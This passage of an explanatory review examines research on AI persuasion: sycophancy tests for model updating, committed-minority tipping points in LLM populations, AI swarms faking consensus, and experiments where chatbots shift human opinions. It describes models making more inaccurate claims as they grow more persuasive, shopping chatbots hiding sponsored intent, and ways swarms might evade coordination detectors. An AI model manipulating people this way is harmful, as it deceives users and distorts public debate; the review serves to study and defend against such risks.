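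Recording the direction of each change distinguishes these two agents. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. A combined accuracy score can hide both kinds of change. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate changed the overall accuracy of Llama agents by only half a percentage point, but their accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions and fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions.

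Measuring the direction of an agent's changes isn't enough if the challenger is usually right, because an agent that always gives in would then look like a good learner. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore varies the content of the message. In one condition, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model receives a reference note with real evidence. In a third, the user presents the same evidence as their own claim. The first condition measures how often the model abandons a right answer under pressure without evidence, and the other two measure how often evidence corrects a wrong one. A model that never changes its answer would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

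A test of whether a model gives way to pressure alone has to exclude new evidence. This is hard because an opinion can itself be evidence, as a doctor's diagnosis is for a patient. *Pander Score* (2026) chooses questions on which a user is unlikely to have information the model lacks, writes prompts without new evidence, and screens them again. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses neutral, agreeing and disagreeing users. If a model gives all three the same verdict, the verdict is the model's own, though it may be biased, whereas a model whose verdict changes to match the user is deferring.

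Researchers can also read the model's reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of questions about images, looks for cases where a model reaches the right answer in its reasoning, then adopts the user's wrong one without citing anything new in the image. This check identifies some clear failures, but it would miss a model that invents a reason for its change.

The most useful test of persistent persuasion is how an agent responds after the first message. Shapira and colleagues suggest Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, as an ideal to compare agents against. Suppose an agent gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.8, and a peer that is independently right 80% of the time disagrees. The two are equally credible, so the agent's probability should fall to 0.5. If the peer then repeats itself without adding anything,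 the probability should stay at 0.5. If the agent instead treated each repeat as new evidence, its probability would fall to 0.2 after the second message and about 0.06 after the third.

An experimenter could give one group of agents the same argument ten times and another group ten independent pieces of evidence, with the speaker right in half of the cases. In the first group, agents that weigh evidence should shift toward the speaker's view mainly after the first message, while agents that give way to insistence would keep shifting. In the second group, both kinds of agent should keep shifting.

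## When several voices repeat the same claim

Hearing a claim from several speakers can affect a listener differently from hearing it several times from one. The speakers may be a majority or a small minority that consistently dissents. Social psychologists have traditionally held that majorities win public agreement quickly, while consistent minorities may change private views more slowly.

### Majorities and consistent minorities

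Solomon Asch, who published his fullest account in 1956, showed groups of students a line and asked each student to say aloud which of three other lines matched its length. People who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Each group had only one real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn.

Participants went along with the majority on about a third of the trials in which it gave a wrong answer, according to a summary in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026). About three quarters of them did so at least once. They conformed most when the majority had three people, and less when even one other person sided with them. Participants who wrote their answers down in private followed the majority much less often, so much of the agreement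 was probably compliance rather than a real change of view.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux tested whether a minority could influence a majority. They put four participants in a group with two people who worked for the experimenters, and asked everyone to name the colour of a series of blue slides. When the two called every slide green, the participants also said "green" in about 8% of their answers. When the two said "green" for only two thirds of the slides, the figure fell to about 1%.

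The pair therefore lost most of its influence when it wavered, even though it still said "green" 24 times out of 36. In a later private test, participants who had heard the consistent pair were more likely to call ambiguous blue-green shades green, even if they had never said "green" aloud. Moscovici later argued that a majority makes people compare themselves with others and worry about rejection, while a minority that won't give way makes them reconsider the question.

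If this theory is right, persistence should help a persuader, because a minority gains influence by being consistent. But the 8% effect is small, and most people have little at stake in the colour of a slide.

### Committed minorities and tipping points

A committed minority is a small group that never gives up its position, while everyone else can change theirs. Researchers often study such groups with naming games, in which players try to pick the same name for something as their partner. No name is better than another, so a group that settles on one has formed a convention, like shaking hands as a greeting.

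In a simple mathematical version, each agent knows one or both of two names, A and B. At every step, one agent says one of its names to another. If the listener already knows that name, both agents forget the other name. Otherwise, the listener adds the name to its list. Committed agents know only A and never learn B.

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Jierui Xie and colleagues showed that this model has a tipping point when about 10% of agents are committed. If 5% of a very large population is committed to A and everyone else starts with B, the equations settle with about 89% of the population still knowing only B. With 9% committed, the figure is 74%. Once the committed share passes a threshold just below 10%, that stable state disappears and everyone switches to A.

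With few committed agents, an agent that has just learned A will probably meet a B speaker next and forget A. As the committed share grows, more agents know both names and can convert one another to A. In the averaging models described earlier, by contrast, a single stubborn agent could eventually win without any minimum share. A small committed group in the naming game can also win by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with population size.

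In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a minority could change a group's convention. They ran ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, who earned money by agreeing with their partners on a name for a person in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, people working with the researchers began to push a different one. The group switched to the new name if they made up at least about a quarter of its members, but not if they were fewer.

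*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) repeated the test with language-model agents. Most groups had 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters, such as Q and M. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its last few interactions (usually five), and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

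The researchers started each group with a full consensus on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the consensus ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure is a single agent in a group of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, while the 67% figure, which is a majority, comes from Llama-2-70B. Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned one of the letters even when no such agents were added.

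Some letters were harder to displace because the agents developed a preference for them, even when their first choices had shown none. A Llama-3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing to match both times, chose Q next in only 45%. Differences like this add up over many interactions. An attacker's chances may therefore depend on a preference that wouldn't show up in tests of a single agent with no history.

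Critics object that the agents might only be reproducing naming games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the researchers deliberately chose a well-known game so they could compare the agents with people and with theory. It also cites the collective biases and tipping points that appeared. Memory of published experiments would not easily explain why the tipping point differed so much between two meaningless letters. Still, results from a familiar game are weak evidence of how agents behave in an unfamiliar one.

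Larger populations still have a tipping point. *Indirect tipping* (2026) simulates committed groups among 100, 1,000 and 10,000 Qwen agents. As the population grows, the share of committed agents needed to tip it approaches the value predicted by equations for very large populations, and chance matters less. A fixed share means more committed agents in a larger population, but that may not be much of an obstacle for someone who can easily copy an agent.

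### Agreement among 1,000 agents

Groups of agents can also agree when nobody pushes them to. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia repeatedly showed one agent which of two arbitrary options each of the others had chosen, then asked it to choose again. Most of the ten models tended to pick the more popular option, although the prompts did not ask for agreement or offer a reward for it. Öz (2026) describes the work in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

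The pattern matched a formula from the physics of magnets. An agent picks option A with probability

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, and β is the "majority force". If 60% choose A, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the agent picks A about 60% of the time, so it roughly mirrors the group. With β = 3, it picks A about 77% of the time, and the majority tends to grow until everyone agrees.

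The majority force weakens as a group grows, so each model has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. Öz gives limits of around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group tested. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, but all of these models are now more than two years old, and the experiment can't show whether the trend has continued.

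De Marzo and colleagues did not include a committed minority, but their result suggests how one might succeed. If agents follow whichever option looks more popular, someone who controls enough of the visible choices could create a small majority and let the other agents enlarge it.

### Why beliefs may not tip like conventions

In a naming game, the best answer is whatever the other players choose, so their choices are the only evidence that matters. Facts such as an author's name or the number of legs on a spider don't depend on how many people agree. Someone answering a factual question can look for other evidence, and someone with a moral view may hold it knowing that most people disagree. Neither necessarily gains anything by agreeing with the next person they meet.

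Short memories also make conventions easier to overturn. Suppose a quarter of the players always use a new name, while the rest still use the old one but will adopt whichever name most of their last five partners used. At any moment, about 10% of the rest would have heard the new name from at least three of those five partners, and when they switched, they would expose others to it. If players considered their last 25 partners instead, only about 0.3% would have heard the new name from a majority. Someone who has believed something for years may be more like a player with the longer memory.

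Even conventions have no universal tipping point. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work in which the tipping point depended on features of the population and on how people met in groups. Ashery and colleagues list estimates of 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership and as little as 0.3% for some changes in language and society. They leave sensitive norms, such as those about gender and race, to future work. A persuader who wants people to accept a false claim therefore can't assume that convincing a quarter of them will persuade the rest.

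### People facing several AI agents

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a message has more influence when several agents deliver it. People in the study discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the person's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. All three versions used the same scripted arguments, divided among the agents. The analysis covers 93 people, who all knew they were talking to AI.

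When the agents disagreed with participants, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. The average change with five agents did not differ reliably from the change with one. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because five agents put too much pressure on them. This backlash is possible but unproven, because the groups had only about 30 people each and the results for three and five agents did not differ reliably either. The advantage of three agents over one appeared for video games but not for self-driving cars.

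When the agents agreed with people, one agent made opinions more extreme by 0.25 points, three by 0.13, and five by 0.58, so the effect did not increase steadily with the number of agents.

People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one. Only one person mentioned such pressure after talking to a single agent, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. Some of this pressure may have come from the host, another AI agent, which pointed out when the agents agreed with one another. But people who talked to several agents did not report relying more on the agents' information, nor did they find the arguments more accurate. Song and colleagues think this is because people assume that several AI agents draw on the same data.

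Lee and Lee directly compared a majority with a minority. In their study, 127 people from the United Kingdom and the United States discussed two statements with three GPT-4o agents. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other concerned values or preferences, such as whether customers must always tip. People rated their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds.

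In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the person's first opinion. In the minority condition, one opposed it and two supported it throughout. The third condition began the same way, but the two supporters switched sides in the third and fourth rounds. The table shows averages over the four rounds, calculated from the study's statistical model. "Net change" is movement towards the opposing side, so a negative figure means people became firmer in their first opinion.

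| Condition | Size of change, facts | Net change, facts | Size of change, values | Net change, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Minority | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Spreading minority | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

On factual questions, the majority produced the largest changes, but in both directions. A single dissenter moved people about as far towards its side, on average, as three agents did. The differences in net change between conditions were not statistically reliable. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without opposition, and some people would probably have moved away from a strong first opinion anyway. The agents opposed the first answer whether it was right or wrong, so some of the changes may have corrected mistakes.

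The experiment offers little support for the idea that minorities change private views more deeply. Participants' reports of whether their beliefs had really changed did not differ between conditions, and nobody checked their opinions after the session. Participants rated the agents in the minority condition as more trustworthy than those in the majority condition. But that rating averages all three agents, two of which took the participant's side in the minority condition, so it doesn't show that participants trusted the dissenter more.

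Their comments show that agreement can help or hurt a group of persuaders. Someone who watched the minority view spread wrote, "I felt I must have missed something." Others who faced a majority found its agreement repetitive or suspected it was scripted. Dissent seemed stubborn when it was vague and repeated, but specific dates and definitions persuaded some people to reconsider.

### The argument that AI swarms can fake a consensus

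Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that coordinated AI agents could make a fringe opinion look like a common one. *Science* published the article in January 2026. Its 22 contributors include Baronchelli and Garcia, who worked on the experiments with groups of agents. The core of the argument rests on three premises:

1. People treat agreement among apparently independent others as evidence, and adjust their own opinions to it.
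2. One operator can run many AI personas that pass as independent people.
3. Enough people see what these personas post.

If all three are true, an operator could plant the same claim in many communities and have personas support it in different words and "like" each other's posts so that the claim seems popular. Real users who believed it might then repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues expect the effect to depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money, and note that people may respond by trusting unverified content less.

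It can be reasonable to treat the number of people who agree on a claim as evidence for it. Suppose five people are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely. If they all reach the same answer independently, the probability that it is right is about 88%. If one of them controls all five accounts, the probability is still 60%, because the accounts express only one opinion. A reader who mistakes the second case for the first will be far too confident in the answer.

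There is fairly good evidence that people make this mistake when they estimate what others think. Weaver's participants gave higher estimates of public support even when all the repetition came from one person. The evidence that people make the mistake when forming their own beliefs is weaker. Asch's participants often gave wrong answers aloud without accepting them, and people who knew they were facing several AI agents felt pressure but did not find the arguments more accurate. A hidden swarm could be more persuasive, because its readers would not know that the voices share a source. An experimenter could test this by showing all participants the same messages, telling only some participants about the common operator, and asking everyone privately about their beliefs some weeks later.

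People correctly identify AI-written text only 50–52% of the time, barely better than chance, according to research cited in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). This only partly supports the premise that AI personas can pass as independent voices. An account can look coordinated even when its text looks human, and readers who follow a persona for months have more to judge than a single passage.

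Platforms detect coordination by looking for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade older detectors by varying their language, avatars and posting times. Too much agreement can also make readers suspicious, as it did in Lee and Lee's experiment, so a careful operator might have some personas hesitate or disagree. This could plausibly work, but neither article tests a swarm against a platform's current defences.

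The weakest part of the argument may be the assumption that people see the messages. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election campaign. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and the researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust.

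Schroeder and colleagues attribute these limits partly to the cost and slowness of human labour. AI removes much of that cost, but cheaper writing doesn't create more readers. The Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year and still has few readers. A swarm's success would therefore depend more on getting attention than on the quality of its text. It would need to gain followers or exploit a platform's ranking system. The agents' ability to test many messages and respond to individual users might help, though perhaps not enough.

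Many of the defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose aim to make it harder for coordinated accounts to pass as independent, or to reduce their reach. They include continuous monitoring for coordination, labels on suspicious posts, verified accounts that can remain anonymous, and rules that stop platforms from counting fake engagement when they rank posts. Each has drawbacks. For example, identity checks can exclude people without documents and endanger dissidents, and a detector may mistake a real grassroots campaign for a swarm.

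The full threat is still largely a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines political influence in Mali and Ethiopia, says that as of October 2026 swarms were a "plausible near-future escalation" with capabilities that were "emerging rather than entrenched".

### Simulated swarms

He et al. simulated a swarm by placing 80 AI agents among 200 simulated people. The simulated people were language models with profiles based on real Reddit discussions, which included each user's first position on a topic and how much it had varied. The AI agents argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds. The table shows the share of simulated people who ended up on the AI agents' side.

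| Topic | AI agents' position | Without AI agents | With 80 AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The swarm had a substantial effect on three topics and almost none on the fourth. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures don't fit this well, because without AI agents, 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 80% in favour of feminism. The underlying model's leanings on the topics could also explain the difference, as they did in the EPFL discussions of Bitcoin and veganism.

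Smaller swarms had much less effect. On abortion, 5 or 20 AI agents among 200 simulated people had no detectable effect, and a change appeared only with 40. This looks like the tipping point of a committed minority, but the number of visible messages may matter more than the number of agents. When 80 AI agents posted only every eighth round, their effect almost disappeared. In another test, a single AI agent among 50 simulated people raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts, and to 23.4% when half the people could.

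He et al. also removed the 80 agents partway through. Opposition ended only 1 percentage point above normal when the agents left after round 10, but 5.5 points above normal when they left after round 30. The researchers say that leaving after round 30 was as effective as staying to the end, although agents that stayed raised opposition by 12.5 points in the main experiment. Results may vary too much between runs to estimate precisely how long the effect lasts.

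A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but not how many real people a swarm would persuade. The simulated people could not close the app, grow bored or ask a friend, and the researchers judged their positions from their posts rather than from what they would say in private. The researchers also assumed that people see the swarm's posts, so the simulation provides no evidence that a real swarm would reach an audience.

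He and colleagues checked that the profiles made the simulated people behave more like the Reddit users. With profiles, a score for matching a user's first position rose from 0.39 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, and positions also changed more realistically over time. But those users had not faced 80 coordinated AI agents, so matching their ordinary discussions doesn't show that the simulation predicts how they would respond to a swarm. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* calls social simulation with language models "still unreliable" and cites recent assessments that found the agents inconsistent and biased.

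## What AI persuaders achieve with people over time

One conversation with an AI model can move people's political opinions by about ten percentage points, but much of the change fades within weeks. Further conversations might sustain the change, add to it or just annoy people. Researchers have mostly tested single conversations, so there is little evidence on the effects of repeated ones.

### What one conversation can do

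The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked by text with one of 19 language models. In the persuasion groups, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

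On average, people ended 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have moved people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a gain of about three to four points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because a conversation also contains more text and responds to what the person says.

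*Just the Facts* (2026) studied people who strongly believed a conspiracy theory, with an average belief rating of 80.7 before the experiment. Compared with a control group, a full dialogue lowered belief by 12.5 points and a single AI response tailored to the person lowered it by 10.3, so continuing the conversation added only about two points. Much of a conversation's advantage over a generic message may come from addressing the person's own view once.

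### More claims, including more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight ways of instructing the models, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more people, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

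The models' claims were mostly accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using a second model trained to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of open-weight Llama models by 2.3 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

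In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, models averaged 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. By these figures, a listener would hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one across all conditions.

The false claims may be a by-product of saying more. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

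These results suggest that a persuader who returns with the same facts will gain less than one who brings new ones. But the experiments didn't test this, because no one heard the same case again on a later day.

### AI models against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. The preprint, by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions, first appeared in June. AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models.

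In three of the four experiments, people discussed a UK policy with either a human or an AI model, without being told which. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to provide information. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and many had time to prepare. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each human group moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved them.

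| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they used more facts but did not reliably become more persuasive.

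The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write about as much as a person, at about the same speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation but left the number of exchanges almost unchanged (6.5 and 6.4). Its advantage therefore came from how much it said rather than how long it kept people talking. The experiment limited message length and speed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

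Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, though the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

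Giving away part of a small bonus is real behaviour, but it costs little. The canvassers normally work face to face, but here they had to type to strangers. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped the canvassers from pasting prepared answers.

### How much of the change remains

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

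Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed people for five weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had argued to them that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that US states charge their residents. On a five-point scale that averaged three related questions, the effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21, so 57% remained. Less of the effect lasted when measured by the share of people who supported the tuition policy, which was about 13 percentage points higher at first and about 5 points higher at follow-up. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had nearly the same effect at both times.

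In the longest follow-up, part of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people in September, five to ten months after they had discussed a policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

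Opinions seem to revert quickly at first and more slowly later. If the effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% the researchers found. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month results come from different models and issues.

A few smaller studies don't fit this pattern neatly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a numerically larger effect two weeks after the conversation than immediately after it. But the study had only about 50 participants, and scores also rose after conversations with a neutral chatbot. The gap between the two chatbots grew only from 0.107 to 0.128 on the study's index, so the study is better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew.

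A delayed effect is possible in theory if people forget who made an argument but remember the argument. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested for one a month after a debunking conversation and found none. A reduction of about one point in other conspiracy beliefs did carry over among people whose views had already changed during the conversation.

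*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that a dialogue with an AI initially corrected false beliefs better than a textbook passage, but this advantage shrank over two months. The paper suggests that the dialogue may need follow-up support to maintain it. A persuader promoting a false claim could also use follow-up to make the effect last.

### Meeting the same AI again

Few studies have had the same people talk to an AI about one subject over several weeks. Those described here measure advice, agreement or attachment, and none tests a persistent persuader.

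*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they reported how convinced they still were of their first arguments and how much their opinion had changed.

The paper presents the data for others to analyse and doesn't report whether later conversations changed opinions more than earlier ones. Such an analysis would be limited, partly because the models were told to point out fallacies and keep people on topic, not to defend a fixed position. The paper describes no group that skipped the conversations, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the conversations from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. People who say a conversation changed their mind may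 also misjudge how much it did.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month as they discussed possible misinformation with an AI. Their agreement with the AI during conversations rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in week four. There was no reliable change after week two, so any growing tendency to agree seems to have levelled off. People may have learned to trust the AI, found it easier to agree than to argue, or discussed claims that the AI was right about. Only some of these explanations would make it easier for an AI to persuade people of a false claim.

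Trust may also grow slowly when an AI gives practical help. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people became slightly more willing to take a chatbot's advice over several sessions, by 0.08 standard deviations. In the first session, people took less advice from versions that personalised their answers than from the ordinary chatbot.

The most intensive of these studies is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 others to talk to it once. Participants discussed either personal matters or UK policy debates. The researchers made some versions of the AI friendlier and others more formal by adjusting values inside the model as it produced text.

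At the first session, people rated the friendly versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. Ratings of the AI's helpfulness stayed stable, but people felt less understood by it as time went on. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

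A persuader that relied on charm might therefore lose some of its effect, while one that stayed useful might not. But people can miss a daily conversation without adopting the other party's views, and the published results on appeal and attachment do not show whether the policy discussions changed people's minds.

### What a decisive trial would look like

Hackenburg and colleagues call for testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect of the first. Suppose the first conversation moves people by 10 points, 40% of any change remains a month later, and the persuader talks to them again every month. The table shows the total effect just after each conversation under three assumptions.

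| Conversation | Each adds 10 points | Each restores the first effect | Later ones do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 10.0 | 0.6 |

Even if every conversation worked as well as the first, the total effect would never exceed 16.7 points, because more points would fade each month as the effect grew. The limit would be higher if opinions revert more slowly after the first month, as the longer follow-up suggests. But if the persuader became annoying, later conversations could reduce the total to below the figures in the last column.

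To tell these outcomes apart, a trial would need at least four groups. One would have only neutral conversations. Another would have one persuasive conversation followed by neutral ones, so that its members spent as much time with the AI as everyone else. A third would hear the same arguments every week, and a fourth would hear new arguments for the same position. The AI would have to hold that position whatever people replied. Comparing the last two groups would show whether an AI that talks to people repeatedly needs new arguments to persuade them or can repeat the same ones.

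The researchers would measure opinions before and after every conversation, then again several months after the last one. They would also have to follow up with people who quit, since those who find the persuader tiresome are the most likely to leave. If they analyzed only the people who stayed, persuasion could appear to grow just because irritated listeners had left.

Trials with repeated sessions can keep most of their participants, but they don't always. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of the people assigned to 21 sessions completed the study. In *Talk2AI*, 814 of the 2,644 people who registered (31%) finished four weekly conversations.

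The trial would also have to be large. If opinions typically vary by about 15 points after allowing for each person's starting view, it would need nearly 900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. About two points of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, so a small study could easily miss a lasting effect of return visits.

### Getting people to listen

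In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers recruited the audience. Outside experiments, a persuader has to find people willing to talk, and may find few. Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, in which a person must receive a message before accepting it. An AI that is good at getting people to accept its messages could still have little influence if few people receive them.

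The researchers tested the first step by placing adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. One campaign offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two. If support for a policy were five percentage points higher among those 73 a month later, as in the survey experiment, the campaign would have gained about four supporters.

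Repeated conversations would reduce the audience further. If the 73 people took part in a first conversation and half of the remaining participants agreed to each new one, about nine would take part in the fourth.

The researchers estimate that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video adverts. But they assumed that a chatbot would be as persuasive in the real world as in their experiment, while an advert would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

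The estimates also count a changed answer about a policy as a vote, although the person may not vote that way. They assume that people who answer an advert are as persuadable as paid participants, but the conversations suggested that they were less persuadable.

Newer models may be more persuasive once people are listening. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign adverts, whereas *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models did better than adverts in two survey experiments. But a more persuasive model doesn't necessarily reach more people. Even doubling the effect on those 73 people would produce only about seven supporters instead of four.

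Hackenburg acknowledges this limit in both papers, each written with different co-authors. In the 2026 paper, the researchers note that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message. The policy conversations in that study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers doubt it would be easy to get such sustained attention outside a paid survey.

### Conversations people already have

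An AI persuader doesn't always need to attract a new audience. Chatbots already have hundreds of millions of weekly users, some of whom ask about politics. On social platforms, people also ask chatbots to check claims during public arguments. A persuader in these conversations wouldn't have to pay for adverts or persuade anyone to open a chat.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows how much an assistant might influence someone who comes to it for help. In its experiments, shopping chatbots promoted sponsored products. When a label identified these products and participants knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote some items, most (55.5%) still chose one. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 40.7% did. Some people would have chosen those products anyway, so these percentages don't measure the size of the chatbot's effect.

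A person's choice of product is probably easier to influence than their political views. A shopper wants a recommendation and may have no prior preference, while someone with a view on immigration has reasons to defend it. Many people also make the choice only once, so a shopping assistant's influence doesn't need to last.

The reply also applies mainly to those who control an assistant that people already use. An outside group can't simply put its own persuader in someone else's chatbot. It could try to influence the pages the chatbot retrieves, as the Pravda network may do, or run accounts that join public discussions, though people would still have to notice and read those accounts' posts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give considerable power to the companies that supply it, since they can decide which positions their models argue for.

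### Influence campaigns and a maintainer who refused

Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly shows what persuaders do, which is easier to observe than what they achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues say that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, citing NPR's reporting on campaign text messages and Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, among other sources. This makes the laboratory results more relevant, because such operations can use conversation as well as posts. This evidence doesn't establish how many people took part or changed their minds.

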